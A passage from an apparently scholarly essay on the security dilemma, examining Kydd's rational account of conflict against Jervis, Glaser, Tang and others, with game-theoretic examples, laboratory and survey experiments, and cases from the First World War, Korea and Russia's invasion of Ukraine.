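Powell also doubted that uncertainty could explain long wars. After several years of fighting, both sides usually know a good deal about each other's strength and determination, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. If he is right, using all the available evidence will not always be enough to end a war.

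### Can security seeking alone cause a preventive war?

A and B both want the prize, so Kydd can answer, as with the disputed province, that they are not fighting over safety. That answer is less convincing if the prize matters only for defence. Both sides might want the same heights because either could shell the other from them. But neither would need the heights if each knew that the other would never attack, and knew that the other knew the same about it. So if they fight over the heights, something must have made them expect danger.

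The same holds for another cause of war, which *The Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005) calls the costs of peace. Suppose two equally strong states share a prize worth 1, and each must spend 0.2 on arms over the years to deter the other. Peace is then worth 0.3 to each. A war that costs each side 0.1 and removes the need for arms is worth 0.4, so both would rather fight. If they knew each other to be harmless, however, they could disarm, and peace would be worth 0.5.

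A rational security seeker can attack another because of what the other might become. Suppose that A cares only about survival and knows that B is a security seeker today, but that B has a 2 per cent chance each year of turning greedy, as in the earlier example. B then has an 18 per cent chance of turning greedy within ten years. If B will by then be strong enough to have a 50 per cent chance of destroying A, waiting carries a risk of about 9 per cent. If A can disarm B by force today at a 5 per cent risk to its own survival, attacking is safer.

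In this case, A and B are both fully rational security seekers, and A has no doubt about B's present motives. This is probably the strongest counterexample to Kydd's conclusion, which assumes that security seekers can supply the evidence that matters. Here B can't do so, because it can't prove what a future government will want. Security seekers can therefore fight even if neither suspects the other of being greedy now, if one fears that the other may become greedy later.

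The result in this example depends on the numbers chosen. If the yearly chance of a change were 1 per cent, the risk of waiting would be slightly below 5 per cent and A would stay at peace. B can also reduce the risk by limiting its forces. If a greedy successor then had only a 20 per cent chance of destroying A, the risk of waiting would fall to under 4 per cent. A security seeker should be willing to accept such limits if it can keep enough forces to defend itself, since it would rather give up the means of attack than be attacked. Limits are harder to arrange when the shift in power comes from a growing population or economy, because a government can't easily hold back that growth and a later one could turn it into military power.

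## Does the rational account take the tragedy out of the security dilemma?

A fully rational security seeker can attack a peaceful neighbour because it fears what a future government there might do, and the neighbour can be a fully rational security seeker too. Many people would call such a war tragic. Writers since Butterfield have called the security dilemma tragic in different senses, and Kydd's argument undermines only some of them.

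### What makes a conflict tragic?

A conflict can be tragic because everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. If two security seekers both defect, each gets 0 instead of 2. But two greedy actors who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma also get 0 instead of 1, and few people would call it a tragedy when two thieves cheat each other.

A conflict can also be tragic because nobody meant any harm. Booth and Wheeler use the term "security paradox" for cases where actors that want only to be safer provoke one another until all of them are less safe. They complain that many writers confuse this result with the security dilemma, which they define as the choice leaders face beforehand, when they must interpret another state's weapons and then decide how to respond.

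Some writers call a conflict tragic only if nobody made a mistake, so that better judgement would not have helped. Others call it tragic only if nobody could have avoided it. In the cases discussed so far, a conflict can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

| Conflict | Did both lose? | Did anyone mean harm? | Did anyone reason badly? | Could they have avoided it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
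| Two greedy actors in a prisoner's dilemma | Yes | Yes | No | Only if someone could enforce a bargain |
| Two security seekers that misjudge each other through bias | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with better judgement |
| Two security seekers misled by false reports | Yes | No | No | Yes, with better information |
| A preventive war between security seekers | Yes, on average | Only as a means to safety | No | Only if they could limit the shift in power |
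| Two security seekers that can't both feel safe | Compared with a peace they can't reach | No | Not necessarily | No |

A conflict can be both wasteful and unavoidable only when a better outcome exists but no actor can bring it about alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If no better outcome was possible, the conflict was not wasteful.

In the 2001 essay on the Cold War, Jervis called international politics tragic in the sense that states may want mutual security, or at least be willing to settle for it, while their own behaviour makes it harder to achieve. This definition requires that states lose something and that they not be greedy, but it leaves open whether anyone reasoned badly and whether wiser leaders could have done better.

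### Who is to blame?

Kydd's account is compatible with tragedy in this sense, because it allows that bias may lead two peaceful governments to fight. But Kydd rejects the idea that peaceful actors often fight even when they reason well.

In Kydd's spiral-of-fear game, with the numbers used earlier, an outsider who blamed neither side for a conflict, or both equally, would usually be wrong. Both sides defect in about 45 of every 100 meetings. In about 34 of those, a security seeker is protecting itself against a greedy actor that it has correctly identified. Both sides are greedy in nine and security seekers in only two.

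Jervis called the claim that the Cold War was a security dilemma a "no fault" argument, and he understood its appeal. If the Cold War had ended as Gorbachev hoped, with the Soviet Union still in existence, the argument would have given the superpowers a good basis for reconciliation. On this view, leaders may have been wrong, but they weren't unreasonable, because the evidence was ambiguous and misplaced trust could have been dangerous.

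"Reasonable" is a looser standard than "fully rational". A leader who weighs a false report correctly meets both standards, but one who exaggerates a threat because all the experts do may seem reasonable without making the best use of the evidence. Historians also change their minds about what is reasonable. Jervis notes that their views of French demands for security after the First World War shifted over the following decades.

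### How can a rational state make itself less safe?

Glaser thinks that rational states can spiral, but that Jervis didn't really explain how. Jervis observed that states often can't infer each other's motives from their military forces, so they tend to assume the worst. In a note to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser objects that if weapons reveal nothing about a state's motives, seeing them shouldn't change how much an observer trusts that state.

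It is also unclear why an arms race should leave anyone less safe than at the start. Suppose two states have 100 tanks each. One buys 20 more, and then the other does too. The first state is less secure than when it led by 120 to 100, but as Glaser points out, it is no less secure than before it bought anything. Both have wasted money. For both to be in more danger, something else must have changed. The new tanks might be better suited to attack than to defence, or each state might now trust the other less.

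A buildup lowers trust only if observers think it might have some cause other than fear. Glaser, building on Kydd's arms-race article, says that an observer need only believe it possible that the state already felt secure. In the earlier example of 70 security seekers and 30 greedy states, all the greedy states build, so how much a buildup lowers trust depends on how many security seekers are frightened enough to build too.

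| Security seekers that build | Trust after seeing a buildup |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 70% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 0% | 0% |

If every security seeker would build, observers learn nothing from a buildup and trust stays at 70 per cent. A frightened state that builds looks more like a greedy one when fewer security seekers are frightened enough to build. The biased leaders Jervis described reason as if the last row were always true, while a rational observer uses whichever row is accurate.

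A rational state can foresee that its weapons will frighten its neighbour and still build them, because it may expect to lose more by going without them. Both states can therefore make their best available choice and end up less safe than if neither had built. Kydd's own model produces this outcome without greed or error on either side, and Kydd disputes only how often it lasts.

### Does it matter that goodwill may not last?

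Jervis attributes much of the danger to the situation states face, because nobody can guarantee that today's good intentions will last. He makes this point in his 2001 essay without mentioning Kydd, so it is not a reply to *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing*. Glaser agrees that states can't eliminate this kind of uncertainty.

Uncertainty about future intentions can cause more or less conflict, depending on how states respond to it. Suppose two neighbours are each certain that the other is peaceful, but both keep an army in case that changes. Each understands why the other has one. Since every security seeker would take this precaution, the armies aren't evidence of greed and trust doesn't fall. The neighbours may pay for forces they never use, perhaps for generations, but they have no reason to become hostile. War would require some further problem, such as the rapid shift in power in the preventive-war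 example.

Booth and Wheeler go further than Jervis and put uncertainty at the centre of the subject. They call it "unresolvable" and trace it mainly to two sources. One is the ambiguity of weapons. George W. Bush's administration presented missile defences as protection against limited attacks from countries such as Iran and North Korea, but critics replied that they could also help the United States survive retaliation after striking first. The other source is that leaders can never fully know what their counterparts hope and fear, which philosophers call the problem of other minds.

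Neither source implies that states must always feel threatened. Booth and Wheeler compare uncertainty to a house with many rooms, some much less insecure than others. States that cooperate can become quite secure without ever becoming certain. People can therefore accept that uncertainty is permanent whether they believe that security competition is inescapable or that a global community of trust is possible in principle.

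Booth and Wheeler also say that peaceful states cannot "signal type", a term for which they cite Kydd among others. They mean that no state can convey its peaceful motives with 100 per cent effectiveness. In Kydd's reassurance game a signal can be fully convincing, but the game makes strong assumptions, and Kydd's broader conclusion doesn't require certainty. Permanent uncertainty would refute that conclusion only if it usually kept trust too low for cooperation.

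### What if no arrangement would make both sides feel safe?

Jervis's "deep" security dilemma is a harder case, because the two sides could know each other's motives and still be unable to satisfy both.

Suppose A feels safe only if its army is at least *r* times the size of B's, and B feels safe only if its army is at least *s* times the size of A's. As long as both keep armies, both can feel safe only if *r* × *s* is no more than 1. If each needs only 80 per cent of what the other has, the product is 0.64 and both feel safe with equal armies. If each needs 10 per cent more than the other has, the product is 1.21 and no pair of army sizes makes both feel safe. Both requirements fall when defence has the advantage and rise when leaders are nervous.

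When the product is above 1, better diplomacy can't solve the problem unless it changes one of the requirements. Jervis says the two sides in a deep security dilemma therefore miss no opportunities to radically improve relations. Such a dilemma comes closest to a conflict nobody could have avoided, although the two sides might still agree to compete more cheaply.

A state's security requirements can also be so demanding that they are hard to distinguish from greed. Jervis quotes a minister of Catherine the Great as saying, "that which stops growing begins to rot". A government that believes this may take its neighbours' territory for the sake of safety. Henry Kissinger thought that revolutionary regimes were disruptive mainly because they were too insecure for anyone to reassure. Jervis concludes that conciliating such a state would be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor,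 even though its motives are defensive.

Stalin may have been such a leader. Jervis thinks Stalin could hardly have felt secure unless the United States completely withdrew its power from Western Europe and the Soviet Union had influence over the foreign policy of much of the continent. But foreign enemies also helped Stalin justify repression at home, which gave him a reason not to want better relations. That motive is about keeping power, so he isn't a clear example of a leader who wanted peace and couldn't get it, even if fear explains part of his policy.

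The American side of Jervis's account is closer to tragedy, since he writes that "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains". The United States would gladly have kept the world as it was in 1945. But its leaders feared that a loss in one country would encourage challenges in others, and they didn't believe that defence alone could keep it that way. They therefore tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could.

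Soviet leaders saw no status quo to preserve. In Vienna in 1961, Khrushchev told Kennedy that the Soviet Union opposed imposing its system on other states, but that communism would triumph because history was moving that way. Kennedy replied that minorities associated with the Soviet Union were seizing control in areas friendly to the United States. Even if Khrushchev had been completely sincere, he could not have reassured Kennedy without giving up his belief that history was moving toward communism.

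Jervis concluded that the root of the Cold War was at best a clash of social systems, and that even the best diplomacy would probably not have ended it. That puts him nearer to Kydd than the term "deep security dilemma" suggests. Soviet leaders wanted more than they had, even if they wouldn't run great risks to get it, so the conflict was not simply between two frightened security seekers.

### Which parts could better judgement have prevented?

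Jervis did find parts of the Cold War that the superpowers could have avoided. The outlines of a European settlement acceptable to both were visible by the early 1950s, but the superpowers took almost a quarter of a century to formalise it. He thinks they could have done so sooner if each had understood the other's fears and interests.

The Soviet army in Europe is a clearer example. It was larger than the Soviet Union needed to control its allies, and ready to take the offensive. Jervis sees no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked, all-out attack after 1950, but Western leaders felt they had to assume the worst. The United States developed larger nuclear forces and more ways of using them, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union. A defensive posture would have served Soviet interests better, but few civilian leaders in Moscow knew much about the army's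 offensive policy, and Brezhnev avoided challenging the military.

This part of the story fits Kydd's account well, since it involves a damaging failure of judgement. It also fits Jervis's view that psychology and domestic politics worsen a danger that anarchy already creates. But fear could also restrain leaders, as in the Cuban missile crisis, when both leaders feared war so much that neither pressed the other as hard as he could have.

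*Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* (Jervis 2003, first published in 1999) describes the wider debate as being about how much conflict is unnecessary, meaning that actors fail to agree even though some agreement would suit both. Neoliberals, who emphasise what international institutions can do, think there is a lot of unnecessary conflict. Offensive realists think there is little, because the search for safety itself sets great powers against each other.

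Oddly, Kydd agrees with the offensive realists that when rational actors compete, the conflict is usually real. Kydd's reason, though, is that security seekers usually recognize each other as such, so most of the conflicts that remain involve greed.

### Is wanting security the same as being harmless?

In "The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis" (*Security Studies*, 2009), Shiping Tang drew on Butterfield, Herz and Jervis to identify three essential elements of a security dilemma. The actors live in anarchy, neither has malign intentions towards the other, and they accumulate some power, including some that they could use to attack. A security dilemma can lead to arms races and wars, but it can also exist without them.

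Tang treats misperception as something that can make a security dilemma more severe, as geography and military technology can, but not as its cause. Even if two governments saw each other's weapons clearly, each would still be unsure what the other meant to do with them.

Tang also separates benign intentions from security motives. A state may want only safety and still plan to get it by weakening or conquering its neighbours. Tang counts such a state as malign because it threatens others on purpose. The great powers that offensive realists describe therefore can't be in a security dilemma with each other.

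Glaser instead distinguishes greedy states from security seekers by their motives, so a state that takes territory only to be safer is not greedy. Glaser notes that a pure security seeker facing a greedy rival would see some value in expansion, which would give it the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Some of Glaser's colleagues in game theory objected that an actor's payoffs shouldn't change with its opponent, and Glaser accepted that a better treatment would need a game with several rounds.

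Whether the strongest counterexample to Kydd counts as a security dilemma depends on the definition. In the preventive-war case, A counts as a security seeker because it prefers an assured peace to conquest. By Tang's standard, however, A seems to have malign intentions once it plans the attack, so the two sides are no longer in a security dilemma. Excluding the case from the definition doesn't make the war any less likely.

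Tang's view of the causes of war is close to Kydd's. Tang distinguishes real conflicts of interest, in which two benign states both want the same thing, from imagined ones, in which they only believe that their interests clash. They may also mistake a quarrel they could settle for one they couldn't. But in Tang's scenarios, such states go to war only if at least one badly misreads the other.

Misperception can occur without bias, which leaves a gap between Tang and Kydd. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, for example, Sparta misreads a cooperative act as hostile, then draws the right conclusion from what it thinks it saw. If most severe misperceptions are like this, Tang's scenarios describe fully rational actors that go to war, but if most come from wishful or fearful thinking, the scenarios support Kydd. Rational actors can make both kinds of misperception rarer by checking their information,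 but only the biased kind is a failure of reasoning.

### Can peaceful states stop wanting peace?

Kydd's models begin with two actors whose types are already fixed, which is a common simplification. According to the political scientist Jack Snyder's profile, *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis's work has stressed that actors' preferences and ways of perceiving each other, which most game theory takes as given, drive behaviour in games.

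Mitzen's theory of attachment to routine also challenges the idea that an actor's type is fixed. Mitzen describes how two security seekers could become competitors. At first, each defects because it is unsure of the other. After many rounds, neither has learned what the other wants, but each can predict the other's behavior very well and plan around it. Over time, each comes to see itself as a competitor. A competitor in Mitzen's sense is not greedy for anything in particular, but it no longer behaves as a security seeker would, and a generation later an offer of peace may seem threatening.

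Mitzen also argues that being a security seeker is a role, not a fact about a state alone, and that a state can't keep up the role for long unless others recognise it. Mitzen applies this to the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty and left Afghanistan, but American officials at first treated its efforts as tricks. Mitzen argues that the conflict would have persisted if they had continued to do so. In this view, American recognition was part of what made the Soviet Union a security seeker, whereas a reader of Kydd might say that Soviet motives were gradually revealed.

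Recognition affected what happened next, but that doesn't show that it determined what Gorbachev wanted. If American officials had kept dismissing the withdrawals, Kydd could say they were mistaken about a security seeker, while Mitzen would say the Soviet Union had not yet fully become one. Both would expect the rivalry to continue.

The two accounts differ on how rejection affects a state's aims. Kydd's idea of type would be enough if Soviet leaders had kept the same aims and waited for a more receptive American president. If repeated rejection had changed their aims, their type would have depended on the relationship, as Mitzen says. Jervis argued similarly in 1976 that treating a state as greedy can eventually make it greedy.

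Kydd's conclusion would still hold in a narrow sense after such a change, because the two states are no longer security seekers by the time they fight. But they may have lost their wish for peace because each once feared the other, and an account that looks only at their motives at the outbreak of war would miss that.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Suppose two peaceful governments receive false reports about each other, arm for ten years and never go to war. Booth and Wheeler would call the result a security paradox. Tang would have called the situation a security dilemma even before either government reacted badly to it. Kydd would call it a rare tragic spiral. They could all agree on what happened and on how it might have gone differently.

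Much of the apparent disagreement arises because these writers address different questions. When Jervis says that anarchy creates a danger even without misperception, he is describing the problem that states start with. Kydd's claim is about whether rational security seekers can usually solve that problem. These two views are compatible, since a problem can be real and structural even if competent people usually solve it. Montgomery's objection is about how risky the solution is.

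Jervis and Kydd still have a real disagreement about how much a state's record reveals about its motives, and the possibility that a government will change is a problem for Kydd's argument however one defines tragedy.

Whether the rational account removes the tragedy depends mostly on whether leaders can avoid bias. If all leaders somewhat exaggerated threats and couldn't help it, Kydd would be right that perfect reasoners would rarely fight, and Jervis would be right that peaceful governments often do. Kydd's result would be little comfort to the people living under those governments, but it would suggest that better intelligence and advisers who challenge their leaders' fears could prevent some wars even if anarchy never ended.

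## Do people and governments behave as the rational account predicts?

In Kydd's argument, people who want only safety can still fight if their judgement is biased. Its relevance to real conflicts therefore depends on how close people and governments come to full rationality. Researchers running an experiment can decide who is greedy by setting the payments and then watch what the players do, whereas historians have to infer what a government wanted from what it said and did.

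### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's two-round reassurance game at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, players were paired at random. Each player knew whether they were greedy or a security seeker, but knew only the probability that the other player was a security seeker. This probability, the level of trust, was one third, one half or two thirds. The stake of the first round was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times that of the second, which made 18 combinations of trust and stakes.

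The payments matched the payoffs given earlier for Kydd's game. In the second round, a player received $1 for an outcome worth 2, 67 cents for an outcome worth 1, 33 cents for an outcome worth 0 and nothing for an outcome worth −1. Between the rounds, players saw each other's first move, guessed each other's type for a 50-cent prize and said how confident they were. In each session, players repeated the game between 24 and 43 times and were randomly paired each time.

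The broad pattern fits Kydd's theory. Pairs of security seekers cooperated in the second round most often when the first-round stake was moderate, and less often when it was 0.2 or 2. Both types made fewer cooperative first moves as the stake rose, but greedy players stopped making them at lower stakes. Security seekers' share of the cooperative first moves rose from under 60 per cent at a stake of 0.2 to nearly 85 per cent at a stake of 2. The players noticed this, and a cooperative move raised their trust more when the stake was higher.

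But cooperation was far rarer than the theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations, every pair of security seekers should have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, the cooperation rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, at a stake of 0.6. When trust was two thirds, it peaked at 54 per cent, at a stake of 1. When trust was one third, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1, although all of them should have cooperated at two of those stakes.

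These figures describe pairs, and a pair cooperates only if both players do. If the two players chose independently, a rate of 54 per cent for pairs would mean that about 73 per cent of individual security seekers cooperated. So under the best conditions, most players probably acted as the theory predicts, but a sizeable minority did not.

### Were the players biased?

An unbiased security seeker might still defect because it expects others to make mistakes. Suppose trust is two thirds and the game has one round. A security seeker should cooperate if the other player is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. If all other security seekers cooperate, that likelihood is 67 per cent. If only 70 per cent of them do, it falls to 47 per cent, and defecting becomes the better choice. With trust of 90 per cent, cooperating would still be the better choice if four in ten of the other security seekers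 defected. Low trust leaves less room for others' mistakes, which may be one reason it did so much damage in the experiment.

Yoder and Haynes accounted for this by calculating the best choice given how the other players actually behaved. Even when cooperating in the first round was the better choice by that standard, security seekers defected 43.4 per cent of the time. With trust of two thirds and a stake of 0.6, for example, a security seeker could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in that round and 65 cents by defecting. Other players' errors can therefore explain only part of the shortfall.

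Some of the defectors may have defected because they disliked risk, which is a preference and not a failure of reasoning. But they also judged other players less accurately. After seeing the other player cooperate, security seekers who had defected raised their trust by about 19 percentage points on average, while those who had cooperated raised theirs by about 25. The defectors guessed the other player's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that many of the defectors were irrationally pessimistic. They see worst-case thinking as a trait that some people have, rather than something anarchy forces on people.

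The players stated these beliefs after making their first move, so some defectors may have adopted a pessimistic belief to justify what they had just done. That would also be a bias, but the pessimism would then be partly a result of defecting. Practice didn't seem to reduce the pessimism, since the players behaved much the same at the end of a session as at the beginning.

The subjects were undergraduates playing for about a dollar, so they are an imperfect guide to how foreign ministers behave. Yoder and Haynes point out that many of them were studying in a highly ranked economics programme and probably understood the incentives well, but accept that experienced officials might come closer to the theory. The players' task was easier in that they knew the exact level of trust and the exact stake, which no government does, but harder in that they couldn't talk and knew nothing about the other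 player's ideology, neighbours or past. *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* relied mostly on evidence of that kind, so the experiment tests what one gesture can do between strangers much better than it tests whether states can learn from each other's long records.

### Striking first with nothing to gain

Some of the players in Yoder and Haynes's experiment really were greedy, so the others had something to fear. Other experimenters have removed the reward for greed. In "Preemptive Strike" (2013), the psychologists Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi had two people sit at computers for 60 seconds, each with a red button on the screen. If neither pressed the button, each got 1,500 yen. If one did, that player got 1,400 yen, less than peace would have earned, and the other got 500 and could no longer hit back.

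People attacked much more often when both players had a button than when they alone had one. In "Intergroup Biases in Fear-Induced Aggression" (2017), the same three psychologists repeated the test with 176 people divided into arbitrary groups. People again attacked out of fear rather than spite. It made no difference whether the opponent came from the player's own group.

These attacks can be rational even though they look irrational. A player who presses at once gives up 100 yen if the other player was going to wait. If the other player was also going to press at once, each has an even chance of being first, so pressing is worth 950 yen on average and waiting is worth 500. Pressing is therefore better if the other player is more than about 18 per cent likely to press at once. If one person in five does so, everyone else's fear is justified and they have good reason to press at once too.

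This is the stag hunt's worse equilibrium, which Kydd set aside as unrealistic. The button experiments suggest that it is realistic enough for strangers who can't talk and have only a minute. Those conditions are closer to a military crisis than to ordinary diplomacy. But the players could not be sure that nobody else was greedy. Experimenters control what people are paid, but a few people may still enjoy hurting a stranger even when it costs them 100 yen. Baliga and Sjöström's model shows how such a suspicion can spread to people who have no wish to attack.

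### How people read a rival's concessions

Unlike the players in Kydd's reassurance game, real observers often disagree about what a cooperative move means. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested this with two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under the agreement, Iran gave up about two thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all of its enriched uranium. The people who had needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their opinion of Iran in response to costly signals. Signals meant to reassure doubters therefore widened the disagreement between hawks and doves.

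Different starting points alone would not produce this result. Suppose a dove thinks Iran is 70 per cent likely to be a security seeker and a hawk puts the chance at 20 per cent. Both hear of a concession that a security seeker is twice as likely to make as a greedy state. By Bayes' rule, the dove's estimate should rise to about 82 per cent and the hawk's to about 33. The two estimates rise by nearly the same amount, and the hawk should still be doubtful, but noticeably less than before.

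A hawk whose view doesn't change must think that a greedy Iran would have been almost as likely to make the concession. That isn't absurd, because a government that meant to cheat would also have wanted relief from sanctions. Kertzer and colleagues think the explanation is motivated scepticism, a tendency to look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence. This fits the pattern well, but a survey can't easily distinguish it from honest disagreement about how a greedy Iran would behave. Either explanation makes reassurance harder, because the size of a costly signal depends partly on who receives it, and the sender may not know what the other side's hawks would count as a sacrifice.

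Since Butterfield, writers on the security dilemma have hoped that governments would do better if they saw themselves as the other side sees them. In "Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking", Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested this with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They found signs of security dilemma thinking in both publics, but concluded that scholars had overstated how much perspective-taking helps. It can backfire when people feel that their country's identity or goals are under threat.

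Imagining a rival's position in detail can backfire even when the reasoning is sound. Someone who does it may realise that the rival is frightened, and therefore dangerous if it has a first-strike advantage. Or they may discover that the rival badly wants something they are unwilling to give. Butterfield's remedy works best when the only problem is that one side hasn't noticed the other's fear.

### Do governments do better than individuals?

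A large experiment by Kertzer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that advisers and intelligence agencies will correct a leader's errors. It compared how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. Groups started with higher estimates and changed them less when new information arrived. Resolve is not greed, and a frightened security seeker may be very resolute. But if groups judge greed in the same way, a cabinet that starts out suspicious will be harder to reassure than any of its members would be alone.

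Caleb Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* (2025) has more direct evidence about governments. Pomeroy argues that feeling powerful makes people see more threats because it encourages them to rely on intuition, although one would expect a strong state to feel safer than a weak one. In an experiment, Americans perceived more threat when their country's power was rising than when it was falling. Pomeroy then analysed the text of all the available Cold War documents in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official published record of American diplomacy. In these documents, a stronger sense of American power went with a stronger sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong, and with language typical of intuitive thinking.

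The documents alone would be weak evidence of bias, because a government that grows more powerful takes on more commitments and so may have more to worry about. The participants in the experiment had taken on no commitments, which makes that explanation less convincing. If Pomeroy is right, bias is worst in the states that can most safely take the first step towards reassurance, since a strong state can usually survive a betrayal that would destroy a weak one.

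The players at Purdue did respond to costly signals, and Western leaders eventually responded to Gorbachev's. But people seem to update their beliefs too little, and unevenly. That slows reassurance down, and in a crisis there may not be enough time for it to work.

### How often does fear start a war?

In a preemptive war, a state attacks because it expects to be attacked very soon. If frightened security seekers often fought each other, such wars should be common. In "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980 and found only three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's war with its Arab neighbours in 1967. Reiter thought other motives mattered even in these three.

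Of the three, the 1967 war is the clearest case of preemption. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, so Israel had good reason to expect an attack and struck first. But it is not the clearest case of a war between security seekers, because Egypt did not accept Israel's existence and wanted more than its own security.

Preventive wars, which start from fears about the more distant future, seem to be more common. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, an analysis of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars, classifies 19 to 33 per cent of them as preemptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules, with a best estimate of 29 per cent, or about 23 wars. The share was 15 to 18 per cent between 1815 and 1900, and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. Reiter's three preemptive wars are about 4 per cent of his total. The two lists of wars differ,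 but if both counts are roughly right, most of the 23 were preventive.

This fits the theory quite well. When two sides expect an attack within days, one of them can often still back down, and both know that whoever shoots first will be blamed. But neither side may be able to remove the danger when it comes from a rival's future strength. The strongest theoretical counterexample to Kydd's argument was a preventive war of this kind.

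Still, the 23 wars that began partly out of fear may not all have been between security seekers, because the label "preventive" describes the attacker's timing. A greedy state may attack early because its chance of conquest is slipping away, and a security seeker may do so because its rival really is greedy. A war counts against Kydd only if both sides wanted nothing but safety and neither reasoned badly. Three wars come up repeatedly as candidates.

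### The First World War

There are at least three accounts of how the war of 1914 began.

In the first account, the great powers stumbled into the war. Generals across Europe believed that whoever attacked first would win. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France before Russia was ready, so when Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German leaders felt they had only days to act, and they declared war on 1 August. In 1984 Van Evera called the belief in attack a "cult of the offensive" and argued that it was wrong because machine guns, barbed wire and railways favoured the defenders. If the war came about this way, it came from a shared error about military technology, which is compatible with Kydd's argument.

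In the second account, German leaders wanted to fight Russia before it became too strong. The chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, expected Russia to complete a large rearmament programme by about 1917 and pressed for war while Germany could still win. This resembles the preventive war between A and B, with Germany as A.

Keir Lieber's *The New History of World War I* (2007) draws on newly available evidence to argue for a third interpretation, that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe. They did so "with eyes wide open", knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. If that is right, a greedy state started the war that serves as the textbook example of a spiral, and theorists were wrong to base the spiral model on it.

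The evidence for the second and third accounts overlaps a good deal. In September 1914 the German chancellor's office drew up a list of war aims that included taking French iron ore, turning Belgium into a vassal state and pushing Russia back from the German frontier. The stated general purpose of these aims was security for Germany in west and east "for all imaginable time". Whether historians call Germany greedy or a very demanding security seeker depends on whether they believe that statement. The list was also drawn up five weeks into the war, when the office expected to win, so it is uncertain evidence of what the office had wanted in July.

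The choice matters a lot under Glaser's definition but hardly at all under Tang's, by which a state that plans to make its neighbours into vassals has malign intentions whatever its reasons. But seeking security through domination is unusual, and even on Glaser's terms no arrangement could have made Germany feel safe without making France and Russia feel much less safe.

### China's entry into the Korean War

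Shiping Tang considered ten cases that others had attributed to the security dilemma and accepted only one, China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces had driven the North Korean army out of the South and were preparing to follow it north. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. They crossed it, and Chinese troops began to enter Korea in the second half of October. Truman said publicly in November that the United States had never intended to carry the war into China.

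As far as anyone can tell, Truman's assurances to China were sincere. American leaders did not want Chinese territory, but China had obvious reasons to fear an American army on the Yalu River, next to its most important industrial region. Neither side could easily prove what it would do a year later. If two security seekers have ever fought a war, the fighting between China and the United States in Korea is a good candidate.

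But the Korean War is not a clear case of rational security seekers fighting each other. The United States had gone beyond trying to restore the border and wanted to unify Korea under a friendly government, which is a gain at someone else's expense, although perhaps not at China's. Some historians, notably Chen Jian, have argued that Mao also saw the war as a chance to defeat the Americans and to strengthen the revolution at home and in Asia. And American leaders had received a clear warning and discounted it. Van Evera classes the case as a blunder in his notes. If that's right, the war is an example of what happens when security seekers reason badly, as Kydd would expect.

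Scholars disagree about whether China's intervention was preemptive or preventive. Reiter codes it as preemptive, which implies that China expected an attack soon. Barry Posen, in *Putin's Preventive War* (2025), codes it as preventive, which implies that China feared being in a worse position later. The same telegrams and speeches support both codings because Chinese leaders worried about both.

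The Cold War as a whole isn't a better example. The superpowers never fought each other directly, and Jervis, who was more sympathetic to the spiral model than most, concluded that a clash of social systems was the root cause of the conflict.

### Russia and Ukraine

The argument about Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 follows much the same lines, with the difference that the archives are closed.

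In the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), the political scientist Stephen Walt argues that fear can explain Russia's seizure of Crimea and invasion of Ukraine. In his account, new members joined NATO to become more secure, and the alliance may have had no aggressive designs on Russia, but Russia could still reasonably see their arrival as a threat and respond in objectionable ways. NATO officials who dismissed Russian fears as myths assumed that others could see their good intentions, the mistake Jervis had described decades earlier.

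Posen puts more weight on timing. Avril Haines, then US director of national intelligence, said that Putin saw Ukraine's integration with the West as a significant threat to Russian security, and that he expected military action to become harder the longer he waited. Posen treats this as the reasoning behind a preventive war. He accepts that historians will debate how much strategic calculation drove the decision to invade and how much nationalist or imperialist ideology did.

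Goldgeier and Taylor (2026) argue that fear of NATO was not a major factor in Putin's decision in 2021 to launch a full-scale war. In their account, NATO enlargement was one irritant among many in relations between Russia and the United States, and Ukraine was not close to joining when he made the decision. If Ukraine was not close to joining, that weakens Posen's case but does not refute it by itself, because a preventive war is fought over a future threat. A slow shift in power leaves room for bargaining, so the slower Ukraine's progress towards NATO was, the less reason Russia had to fight in 2022 in particular.

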